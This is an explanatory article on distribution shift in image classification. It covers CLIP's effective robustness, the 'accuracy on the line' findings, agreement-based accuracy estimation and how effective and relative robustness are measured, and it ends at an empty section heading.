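# Effective robustness of zero-shot foundation models and task-specific fine-tuned models

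## Distribution shift, zero-shot classification and fine-tuning

An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Developers usually train it on labelled pictures and test it on others from the same collection. Its accuracy usually drops on pictures gathered in a different way, by an amount that depends on how it was trained. CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in January 2021, can classify pictures from the class names alone, with no training examples from the task. It classifies about 76% of pictures correctly this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. A ResNet-50, a common type of neural network, reaches the same accuracy after training on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. On sketches of the same classes, however, CLIP is 35 percentage points more accurate than the ResNet-50, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation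 Models* (2021). The gap is about as large on ObjectNet, a collection of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) lists 70.0% for CLIP on ObjectNet, while *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) lists 36.6% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101.

Effective robustness is accuracy under distribution shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy would predict. CLIP is one of the best-known foundation models, which are models that developers train on large and varied data and others adapt to particular tasks.

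### Reference tests and shifted tests

In this literature, a distribution is the population of labelled images that a given collection method would yield, and a distribution shift is a difference between two such populations. Measuring the effect of a shift takes two test sets. The reference test set matches the task's training data. For ImageNet, it is the benchmark's validation set of 50,000 images, which most papers treat as the test set. The shifted test set has the same classes, but its images were collected differently. Reference accuracy and shifted accuracy are the shares of these two test sets that a model classifies correctly. Many papers call them in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues avoid those terms because a zero-shot model has not been trained on the reference data, so ImageNet is not "in-distribution" for it in the usual sense.

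Some shifted tests cover only some of ImageNet's classes. For these, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) limits the reference test to the same classes so that the two accuracies are comparable.

They also distinguish synthetic distribution shifts, which come from altering existing images, from natural ones, which come from how people gathered unedited images. Their synthetic shifts include 38 corruptions (such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, artificial fog and JPEG compression), a restyled copy of ImageNet, and adversarial examples, in which an optimiser changes the pixels slightly until the model makes a mistake. The term "natural" can mislead, since it includes a set of drawings, because nobody made it by editing ImageNet's photographs, and a set of photographs that somebody chose because a model failed on them.

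Researchers can define synthetic shifts exactly and apply them to any image, but natural shifts are closer to what a classifier encounters in use when nobody is attacking it. Wortsman and colleagues give this as their reason for concentrating on natural shifts. They evaluated CLIP on all of the following datasets.

| Test set | Contents | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50,000 web photographs (the reference test for the next five) | 1,000 |
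| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 new photographs from a repeat of ImageNet's procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches, about 50 per class | 1,000 |
| ObjectNet | Everyday objects in varied scenes and positions | 113 in common with ImageNet |
| ImageNet-A | Unedited photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | 200 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 2,000 small images from a repeat of the procedure behind CIFAR-10, an older benchmark | 10 |
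| CIFAR-10.2 | A further reproduction of CIFAR-10 | 10 |
| WILDS-FMoW | Satellite images of buildings and land, with shifts across regions and years | 62 |
| WILDS-iWildCam | Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, with a shift to new camera locations | 182 |

The ImageNet variants are still in regular use. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025), which presents a newer CLIP-type model, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) both evaluate on all five except ObjectNet.

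The way the makers of two of these sets chose their pictures affects what a low score means. ImageNetV2 is an attempt to produce no shift at all. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, took pictures from a similar period on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that ImageNet's makers had used, and had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers pick out the valid ones under the original instructions. They rebuilt CIFAR-10's test set in a similar way from the larger collection it came from, with two graduate students as labellers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 pp on ImageNet and 3 to 15 pp on CIFAR-10. Chance cannot explain this, since it moves accuracy by about 1 pp with 10,000 images. When the team kept only the easiest candidate pictures, accuracies almost exactly matched those on the original ImageNet. The scores thus depend heavily on small details of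 how people clean a dataset, even when the labels are right.

ImageNet-A is at the other extreme. Its makers downloaded labelled pictures from Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites, kept those that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, and had people select clear pictures of single objects from what remained. A ResNet-50 therefore fails on this set by construction. Such a filter might also collect mislabelled pictures, because a model that names the object correctly still counts as wrong if the label is bad. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found this problem in some benchmarks. In ImageNet-Hard, a later set with a much stricter filter, 32% of the pictures that came from ImageNet have no correct label. For ImageNet-A the estimate is 10%, about the same as the 11.1% in ImageNet's own validation set. The ImageNet-A estimate comes from one annotator's check of a sample (the 95% interval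 runs from 5% to 16%), but it gives no sign that bad labels make the set hard.

### Why the drop counts as a failure

Any classifier would lose accuracy on a new test set with more ambiguous images or worse labels, so a drop does not by itself show a defect in the model. Taori and colleagues therefore chose natural shifts whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, reasoning that an ideal classifier should show no substantial accuracy gap on them. They note that ObjectNet may have label problems, though a large drop remains after allowing for these.

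*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) gives more direct evidence by comparing five trained humans with a range of models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The five, who all co-wrote the paper, studied the 1,000 classes using a 400-page guide that the team had written. Each then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, half from each test set, in shuffled order. Because 18% of ImageNet's validation images have more than one correct label (for example, a desk with a monitor and a coffee mug on it), Shankar and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched any of them.

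Four of the five people scored 0.7 to 0.9 pp lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, and one scored 0.5 pp higher. The models lost 5 to 8 pp. A ResNet-50, for example, fell from 84.2% to 75.7%. The gap between people and models persists when they start from similar accuracy, so people's higher ImageNet scores don't fully explain it. One person scored 95.7% on ImageNet and 94.8% on ImageNetV2, while a large network trained on a billion Instagram images scored 95.5% and 89.6%.

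These humans have nearly the same accuracy on both sets, so a classifier can handle the difference between the sets. The new test alone therefore cannot explain the models' drop in accuracy, which counts as a failure to generalise. The argument holds even if models are more accurate than people overall. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that newer models had overtaken the best of the five humans across all ImageNet classes, though not on the classes of inanimate objects.

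With 1,000 pictures per set, the experiment could miss a true human drop of 1 or 2 pp, but probably not one of 5 pp. Three of the labellers had annotated these images before and had to stay away from them for six months. The other two had never seen them, and their results look the same. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) provides only a weaker check for CIFAR-10.1. The researchers looked through the new images that most models got wrong and found all of them recognisable. For sketches and renditions, the case for human robustness is mostly extrapolated from photographs, since someone who can name a lemon in a photograph can usually name it in a drawing.

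### How CLIP becomes a classifier

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) consists of two neural networks. The image encoder, g, turns a picture x into a vector of d numbers, and the text encoder, h, turns a text s into another vector of d numbers. Both vectors are rescaled to length 1. The similarity of the picture and the text is the inner product ⟨g(x), h(s)⟩, which is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding entries. It is larger when the two vectors point in more nearly the same direction.

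The training data are pictures from the web together with the text that accompanied them, about 400 million pairs, so nobody has to label anything by hand. A single training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of B image-caption pairs (x₁, s₁), …, (x_B, s_B).
2. Encode every image and every caption.
3. Compute the similarity of each image with each caption. This gives a B × B table in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal.
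4. Adjust the weights of both encoders so that each diagonal entry rises relative to the other entries in its row and column.

CLIP in effect has to pick out the caption that belongs to a given image from all the captions in the batch, which number 32,768 according to OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement. OpenAI first tried a model that generates the text from the image, but in its small and medium-sized experiments the matching task was 4 to 10 times more efficient at reaching a given zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet.

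The same matching then serves for classification. Suppose the task has k classes with names c₁, …, c_k:

1. Write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a {class}".
2. Encode the k captions with the text encoder.
3. Encode the picture with the image encoder.
4. Choose the class whose caption is closest to the picture, meaning the one with the largest inner product.

A zero-shot classifier uses only a pretrained model and the class names, with no training examples from the task. For example, CLIP can tell dogs from cats by checking whether "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat" matches the picture better. "Zero-shot" refers only to the task's examples, since CLIP's web training data include many pictures of dogs, with captions instead of class labels.

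This procedure has the same form as the last step of an ordinary classifier. An ordinary network also turns a picture into a vector of d features, and its final linear layer multiplies that vector by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, one column per class:

f(x) = g(x)ᵀW

The output f(x) is a list of k scores, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. The caption vectors h(s₁), …, h(s_k) form the columns of a matrix W_zero-shot, so the j-th entry of g(x)ᵀW_zero-shot is ⟨g(x), h(s_j)⟩, the similarity compared in step 4. The caption vectors are therefore the weights of a final linear layer, computed from text rather than learned from labelled examples as in an ordinary network. For ImageNet and CLIP's ViT-L/14 model, d is 768 and k is 1,000, so the matrix has 768,000 entries. The classifier needs the text encoder only once, to compute these entries.

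The wording of the captions matters because it sets the weights. OpenAI found that the classifiers can be sensitive to phrasing and sometimes take trial and error to get right. A common remedy is to encode a few variants for each class ("a photo of a…", "a picture of a…") and use the average vector as that class's column.

### Linear probes and end-to-end fine-tuning

Zero-shot classification is often not accurate enough for a particular application. OpenAI reported that CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at counting the objects in a picture. It correctly classified just 88% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, compared with 99.75% for people, and did worse than task-specific models at telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species. Anyone who has labelled examples of the task will therefore want to train the model further on them. The two standard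 ways to do this differ in which weights the training may change.

A linear probe keeps the pretrained image encoder fixed and trains only a classifier, the matrix W, on its features. For ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, this means training 768,000 weights, compared with roughly 300 million in the image encoder. Some researchers initialize W with random values or zeros, and others with W_zero-shot. Linear probing raises CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the reference test, from 76.2% to 85.4% in the figures that Wortsman and colleagues list.

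End-to-end fine-tuning changes all the weights, both W and those of the image encoder. Like training W alone, it minimises the cross-entropy loss summed over the labelled examples, usually with a regularisation term such as a penalty on large weights. The cross-entropy loss is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Because the encoder's weights change, the vector it produces for a given picture is no longer the one it produced after CLIP's training on captions.

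## Accuracy on the line: how accuracy on new data tracks accuracy on familiar data

To judge whether CLIP loses unusually little accuracy on sketches or odd viewpoints, we need to know how much an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy would lose. Older theory typically guarantees only that a model's two accuracies differ by no more than some measure of distance between the two distributions, which allows almost any shifted accuracy when the distributions are far apart. Recht and colleagues had already found a much more regular pattern with their rebuilt test sets, where shifted accuracy plotted against reference accuracy fell nearly on a straight line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely this pattern holds and named it "accuracy on the line".

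### The procedure and the rescaling

For each pair of datasets they took the same steps:

1. Train many models on the reference data, varying the architecture, the amount of data, the random seed and the optimisation method.
2. Test every model on a reference test set and on a shifted one.
3. Rescale both accuracies, plot each model as a point and fit a straight line.

They trained more than 3,000 models and ran over 100,000 evaluations, counting versions saved partway through training. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large convolutional networks.

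The rescaling matters because accuracy stops at 100%, so a relation that is straight in the middle of the range has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues used the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), has nearly the same effect. The fitted line is then

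Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ slope × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + intercept

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309 for 50 networks on ImageNetV2. By that line, a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet should get about 64% on ImageNetV2, and a model with 90% should get about 82%. The drop shrinks from 12 to 8 percentage points although both models are exactly on the line. Comparing only the drops would make the second model seem more robust, so effective robustness uses the line as its baseline instead.

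The rescaling does not create the pattern. On ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.2, a straight line through the raw accuracies already has an R² of 0.98, and the probit or logit raises it to 1.0 after rounding. (R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.)

### What moves a model along the line

Most of the shifts that Miller and colleagues examined gave very tight fits:

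| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, with the same classes but pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), after pretraining on ImageNet | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
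| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam), from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite scores on the shifted test are for each model's worst-scoring region. The wildlife scores are macro F1, which weights every species equally, and they have larger measurement error.

They then varied one thing at a time. On CIFAR-10, they trained a ridge regression on raw pixels, a model with random features and a ResNet, each with a wide range of settings, such as 18 to 101 layers for the ResNet. They tested the ResNets after each of 350 passes through the data, and also trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 40,000 of the 50,000 images. In each case the models stayed on the same line, with R² of about 0.99. The same happened with CINIC-10, artificial fog and satellite images. So a small network, or one that stopped training early, has the shifted accuracy that its reference accuracy predicts. More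 data of the same kind raises shifted accuracy only by the amount the line predicts.

On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the linear fit predicts poorly for models with low accuracy. ImageNet-A needs a two-piece fit, with the pieces meeting at ResNet-50's accuracy, presumably because of how its creators chose the images.

A high R² is also weak evidence that every model lies close to the curve, because a wide range of accuracies inflates R². Miller and colleagues therefore state their hypothesis in terms of distance. For shifts such as ImageNet to ImageNetV2, they conjecture that every model trained on the reference data by empirical risk minimisation (minimising the average loss on the training examples) falls within 1 pp of the curve.

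Being above the line is not enough to recommend a model. If the earlier model, with 76% accuracy on familiar data and 64% on new data, guessed at random on half of all pictures, its accuracies would fall to about 38% and 32%. The line predicts only about 27.5% on new data for a model with 38% on familiar data, so the altered model would be about 4.5 pp above the line despite being much worse on both tests.

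### A Gaussian model with a straight line

Miller and colleagues describe a simple setting in which the line can be derived mathematically. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x is a list of d numbers, equal to yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed vector and the noise in each coordinate is normal with standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ predicts the sign of θᵀx.

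The classifier is right when y·θᵀx is positive. This quantity is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, so

accuracy = Φ( θᵀμ / (‖θ‖σ) )

and the probit of the accuracy is just θᵀμ/(‖θ‖σ), the ratio of signal to noise along the classifier's direction. In this setting the probit is the natural scale.

Now the distribution shifts. The class means shrink or grow by a factor a, the noise by a factor c, and the means also move by a distance b in a random direction:

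μ′ = aμ + bΔ, σ′ = cσ

Here Δ is a random vector of length 1 that has nothing to do with the classifier. Putting μ′ and σ′ into the formula for accuracy gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) · Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + (b/(cσ)) · (θᵀΔ/‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope a/c. The second is the deviation from it, and its last factor is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ. In many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction fixed beforehand, so this cosine is close to zero. More exactly, the chance that it exceeds z in size is at most 2e^(−dz²/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, the deviation is therefore no larger than

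(b/(cσ)) · √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

which shrinks as 1/√d. For K classifiers at once, 2K/δ takes the place of 2/δ, so the bound grows only slowly with the number of models.

If a = 0.7 and c = 1, a reference accuracy of 95% (a probit of 1.645) corresponds to a probit of 0.7 × 1.645 = 1.151 on the new data, which is an accuracy of about 87.5%. With b = 0.5, σ = 1 and δ = 5%, the deviation from this value is at most about 0.004 on the probit scale when d = 100,000, or less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. When d = 100, it could reach about 3 percentage points.

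In a simulation with d = 100,000, linear classifiers fell on the predicted line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests did too, although the theorem does not cover them.

The theorem explains why real trends are straight better than it explains where they lie. Its line has no intercept, so a model with 50% accuracy on familiar data also has 50% on new data, whereas the fitted line for ImageNetV2 has an intercept of −0.309. The theorem's setting also has only two classes and is not meant to describe real images. Mania and Sra's explanation, which Miller and colleagues discuss, is instead based on similarity between models' mistakes. It gives an approximately linear trend when a weaker model rarely gets an image right that a stronger one gets wrong.

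### What pretraining can add

The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier. This holds for a model trained only on reference data, because those data contain no information about the direction of the shift. It may not hold for a pretrained model, because θ can partly align with Δ if the pretraining data resemble the shifted data. The cosine between θ and Δ is then no longer near zero. In the example above, a cosine of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the probit and raises the shifted accuracy from 87.5% to about 92%, while the reference accuracy stays at 95%.

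Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a third distribution whose means were close to those of the shifted distribution. Accuracy rose on the shifted data and fell on the reference data, and the models trained with each amount of extra data seemed to form a separate line.

In their experiments with real images, pretraining only sometimes lifted models off the line. On satellite images, networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned scored higher on both tests than networks trained from scratch but stayed on the same line. A linear probe on CLIP did not clearly leave that line either. On wildlife photographs, fine-tuned ImageNet networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models that used weight decay, a penalty on large weights, tended to lie above the line for those that didn't. However, the models with the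 best scores on both tests used no weight decay.

"Accuracy on the Line" conjectures that the difference arises because ImageNet contains photographs from many viewpoints. This could help with a new camera in a forest, but hardly with satellites, which always look straight down. The paper does not test this conjecture, but it fits the Gaussian model, in which pretraining helps only if it carries information about the particular shift.

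CIFAR-10 allowed a cleaner comparison because its ten classes all occur within ImageNet's thousand, so Miller and colleagues could test ImageNet networks on it without further training. These networks formed a separate line from the ordinary one for models trained on CIFAR-10, and their accuracies on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 were closer to equal. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 fell on the ordinary line. Two zero-shot CLIP models lay slightly above the ordinary line, but below the ImageNet networks that had not been fine-tuned.

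This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from training on the reference data, which favours patterns that happen to work better there. The rest seems to occur because the new test is harder for current models, since even the networks that weren't trained on the reference data lost some accuracy, though people do about equally well on both.

### Shifts without a line

Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and the task is to say whether an image contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data, with different staining and imaging. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% reference accuracy scored from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the shifted test set.

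They tested several possible causes of the weak correlation. Averaging ten training runs per model left R² at about 0.39. Pretraining on ImageNet did not help, with an R² of 0.05. Randomly changing the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, raised R² to 0.77, and to 0.95 after averaging over runs. However, these models all had high reference accuracy, so they provide no evidence about whether the correlation holds for less accurate models.

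The linear trend may be missing partly because the test set's many images come from only 10 slides, so they are far from independent. When the team built a test set from one or two CIFAR images per class, each copied many times with small alterations, the trend also broke down. Doing the same to the training images weakened it much less.

Overlap between training and reference data can also disrupt the trend. In an early version of the wildlife benchmark, some reference images came from the same burst of photographs as training images. Fine-tuned models then had similarly high scores on the reference data, but their scores on the shifted data varied widely, so they formed a nearly vertical line when plotted.

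Random noise gives a case that the Gaussian theory does explain. If the natural variation of the data differs by direction, with covariance matrix Σ, adding equal noise in all directions changes Σ to Σ + s²I. The ratio between a classifier's two probit accuracies then depends on

1 + s²‖θ‖² / (θᵀΣθ)

This number is the same for every θ only if Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise some classifiers lose much more accuracy than others, particularly those that rely on directions in which the clean data vary little compared with the noise. The theory therefore predicts a close linear fit if the noise has the same covariance as the data. When Miller and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, the fit had an R² of 0.44 for noise that was equal in all directions and 0.93 for noise with the covariance of the images.

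#### Memorised label errors

The trend can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that higher reference accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy when models memorise wrong training labels and the data also contain many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the class. The relevant features cannot account for a wrong label, so a model that fits one has to put weight on irrelevant features. This barely lowers accuracy on the reference test, but a shift in the irrelevant features can then change the model's answers.

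Their theorem is about a linear classifier that uses m nuisance features, with weights between w_min and w_max in size. It assumes that the shift leaves the relevant features alone and pushes the nuisance ones, on average, against the classifier's weights with strength g. The shift in each nuisance feature is independent, with spread s. Let C be the highest score that the classifier gives to any input. If C is less than m·w_min·g, the chance that the shift flips a correct positive answer is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

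Γ = m(w_min·g − C/m)² / (2s²w_max²)

With weights and spread of 1, g = 0.5 and C = 10, the bound is about 89% for 50 nuisance features and over 99.9% for 100. More training data can make this worse because, at a fixed rate of label errors, a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with one useful feature out of 300, more data raised accuracy on the reference data but lowered it on the shifted data.

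Sanyal and colleagues found the same reversal with images. In one experiment, they coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label. Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data rose together when label noise was low but moved in opposite directions when it was high. In another, they trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which region correlated with class, and applied label noise with probability 0.5. The two accuracies were negatively related among networks that fitted every training label. The relation stayed positive, though weaker than without noise, among networks that did not fit every label because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size.

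At least in these data, the reversal occurs only with heavy noise and full memorisation. A noise probability of 0.5 is far above the roughly 11% of ImageNet validation pictures that lack a correct label, so ordinary benchmarks may well not show the reversal.

#### A curve instead of a line

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a class that holds in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. For example, cats may appear mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models on each of several datasets where a majority group made up, for instance, 90% of the training data and a minority group 10%. The shifted test had equal shares of both. The accuracies then follow from those on the two groups:

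reference accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

shifted accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

If the majority group makes up 90% of the reference data and half of the shifted data, a model whose majority accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while its minority accuracy falls from 60% to 50% improves from 87% to 90.5% on the reference data but drops from 75% to 72.5% on the shifted data. Liang and colleagues found ranges where gains on the majority came with steady losses on the minority. Plotted against each other, the two groups' accuracies formed a curve that they call a "moon shape". The probit scale straightened this curve when there were no spurious correlations, as Miller and colleagues would expect, but the curve remained when there were.

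To check the cause, researchers kept the number of training images at 10,000 and changed only how strongly a misleading feature correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more the relation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data curved. Several training methods designed for distribution shift produced the same shape.

### Agreement on the line

Fitting the line takes labelled shifted images, which are often costly to get. Baek and colleagues found a way round this that uses agreement, the share of images on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong. Agreement needs no labels. When accuracy lies on a line, they found, agreement between pairs of networks lies on one too, with almost the same slope and intercept. This gives a simple method:

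1. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the reference images and on unlabelled shifted images.
2. Put both on the probit scale and fit a slope and an intercept.
3. Apply these to each network's reference accuracy to estimate its shifted accuracy.

On ImageNetV2, the agreement line has a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, the agreement line gives an estimate of 66% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the accuracy line gives 64%. This 2-point gap is close to the method's average error there, which is 2.1 percentage points.

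A refined version, which also uses each network's agreement with the others, was off by 1.1 pp on average for CIFAR-10.1 and 1.3 pp for satellite images. It did worse on CIFAR-10.2 (3.9 pp), where the two slopes differed by more than chance would explain. Saved versions from a single training run can replace a set of separate networks, with errors of 2.2 pp on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 pp on ImageNetV2.

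On Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a tight line, so a user can see from agreement, without labels, that the estimate is doubtful. The estimates there were off by about 5 pp on average. The matching slopes seem to be peculiar to neural networks, since Baek and colleagues found that the two lines differ for random forests, kernel machines and other classical models.

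Spurious correlations are a more serious difficulty. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, agreement was higher than accuracy when the training data contained a misleading feature, so the method would overestimate accuracy on the shifted data. Networks that learn the same shortcut make the same mistakes, and shared mistakes count as agreement just as shared correct answers do.

Later work still uses agreement to predict accuracy without labels. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of such methods, reports that plain agreement ranked models almost correctly on ImageNet-R (a rank correlation of 0.926) and on RxRx1, a set of cell images (0.979). Earlier theory had required the models' confidence to match their accuracy, which was not the case on these sets. However, in the comparison in *ALSA* (2025), each existing method had an error above 10% on at least one dataset, while the paper's own estimator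 stayed below 10% on all of them.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies still find the linear trend on most benchmarks, and disagree with older work mainly about what it means. Some take the trend for granted. For example, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), a study of language models, treats the link between performance on familiar and new data as a known effect and removes it statistically before looking for other effects.

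Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present the most extensive challenge to accuracy on the line in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They asked whether a shifted test set with a strong positive trend overall may contain a large group of images on which the trend is negative. For each dataset, they trained 710 to 4,200 models and recorded which shifted images each classified correctly. They then searched for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with reference accuracy. Trying every subset is infeasible, so their method gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

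Searching for a negative correlation could produce one by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on other models. The results held up, though less strongly when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets of images still showed the positive trend. The images that most models got wrong showed a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

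The size of the subset with a negative correlation varied widely. For chest X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data, the correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images and −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For wildlife photographs from a new camera, it was 0.89 over all 6,122 images and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000, many of them showing animals partly hidden or in infrared. On PACS, where the shifted images are sketches, only about 6% of the images were in such a subset.

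The X-ray result is hard to dismiss as a corner case because it covers most of the test. But a subset chosen for its negative trend is not a sample anyone would meet in practice, and the overall line still correctly describes the test as a whole. That line cannot show that better models improve on every kind of image in the test. The seven test sets do not include the ImageNet variants on which CLIP's advantage is best known.

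Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks showing accuracy on the line are unsuitable for testing whether models depend on spurious features. They derive the conditions under which a shift exposes that dependence, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still showed the line. If they are right, many benchmarks contain no harmful change in the spurious features, so a straight line on these benchmarks is not evidence that models avoid relying on such features.

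*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) finds that reference accuracy and similar measures only weakly predict performance on images from classes the network never trained on. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and then fitted linear probes on their features for the new classes. Miller and colleagues studied a different problem, in which the classes stay the same. The CIFAR-10 networks' reference accuracies also lay between 88% and 95%, a narrow range that makes any trend hard to see.

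Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested zero-shot image-text models on the subsets where ordinary models showed a reversed trend. The correlation for the zero-shot models stayed positive, from 0.62 on VLCS, a set of everyday objects, to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on Camelyon17. They warn against taking this as proof of robustness. Both tests are equally new to a zero-shot model, so it is not particularly likely to learn the shortcuts in the reference images. Many of these datasets are also public, and the pretraining data may have included both sets of images.

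## Measuring effective robustness, and the result for zero-shot CLIP

The fitted line predicts an ordinary model's accuracy under the shift, so a model's distance above the line shows how much better than expected it handles the shift. Taori and colleagues proposed this distance as a measure in 2020, before CLIP existed, to separate gains in robustness from the gains on shifted tests that come with higher accuracy on the unshifted test.

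### Effective and relative robustness

They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the reference test to 75% on the shifted test, and the other from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is slightly better on the shifted test, but it lost 14 percentage points (pp), while the 80% model lost only 5. An ordinary model with 10 pp more reference accuracy would lead by much more than 1 pp on the shifted test.

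Effective robustness, written ρ, corrects for this by comparing a model with the fitted line. The baseline trend, β(x), is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with reference accuracy x. On the logit scale, logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b, where a is the slope and b the intercept. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f)

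A model on the line has a ρ of zero. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 ImageNet models. They left out models that used a robustness technique or extra data, because these would have raised the baseline and hidden part of the effect they were looking for.

The calculation for zero-shot CLIP on ImageNetV2 needs only two accuracies. ViT-L/14@336px, the best of the original CLIP models, takes 336 × 336 pixel images and classifies 76.2% of ImageNet and 70.1% of ImageNetV2 correctly. Suppose the trend is logit(β(x)) = 0.9 × logit(x) − 0.5, with round numbers chosen for illustration, not taken from a published fit.

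1. Put the reference accuracy on the logit scale: ln(0.762 / 0.238) = 1.1637.
2. Apply the line: 0.9 × 1.1637 − 0.5 = 0.5473.
3. Convert back to an accuracy: 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5473)) = 0.6335, or 63.4%.
4. Subtract: ρ = 70.1% − 63.4% = +6.7 pp.

The value of ρ depends somewhat on which line is used. The line that Baek and colleagues fitted to 50 real networks predicts 64.3%, which makes ρ +5.8 pp. On either line, ρ is far larger than chance would produce, so the advantage is real.

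The illustrative line predicts 67.9% and 81.4% for the two hypothetical models, so the 80% model has a ρ of +7.1 pp and the 90% model a ρ of −5.4 pp. The 90% model is still the better choice for classifying the shifted pictures, because it gets one more picture in a hundred right.

For this reason Taori and colleagues added a second measure, relative robustness. If a technique turns model f into model f′, then

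τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

A useful technique needs both ρ and τ to be positive. If only τ is positive, the technique raises shifted accuracy, but by no more than we would expect from the gain in reference accuracy, as with a larger network. If only ρ is positive, the new model does better on shifted images than its reference accuracy predicts, but it classifies fewer of them correctly than the model it came from.

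Adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples, often has the second problem. Taori and colleagues measured it on two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, where a model had to classify every frame in a group of nearly identical neighbours correctly. Adversarially trained models had an average ρ of +6.7 pp on the first set and +4.9 pp on the second, but among ResNet-50 networks, average τ was −8.5 pp and −0.7 pp. The training made their answers steadier from frame to frame, but it lowered their accuracy so much that networks trained without it still did better on the worst frames.

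τ compares a model with the one it came from. Zero-shot CLIP did not start out as an ImageNet classifier, so it has no τ unless somebody picks a counterpart for it, and most claims about its robustness are claims about ρ.

### What the 2020 testbed found

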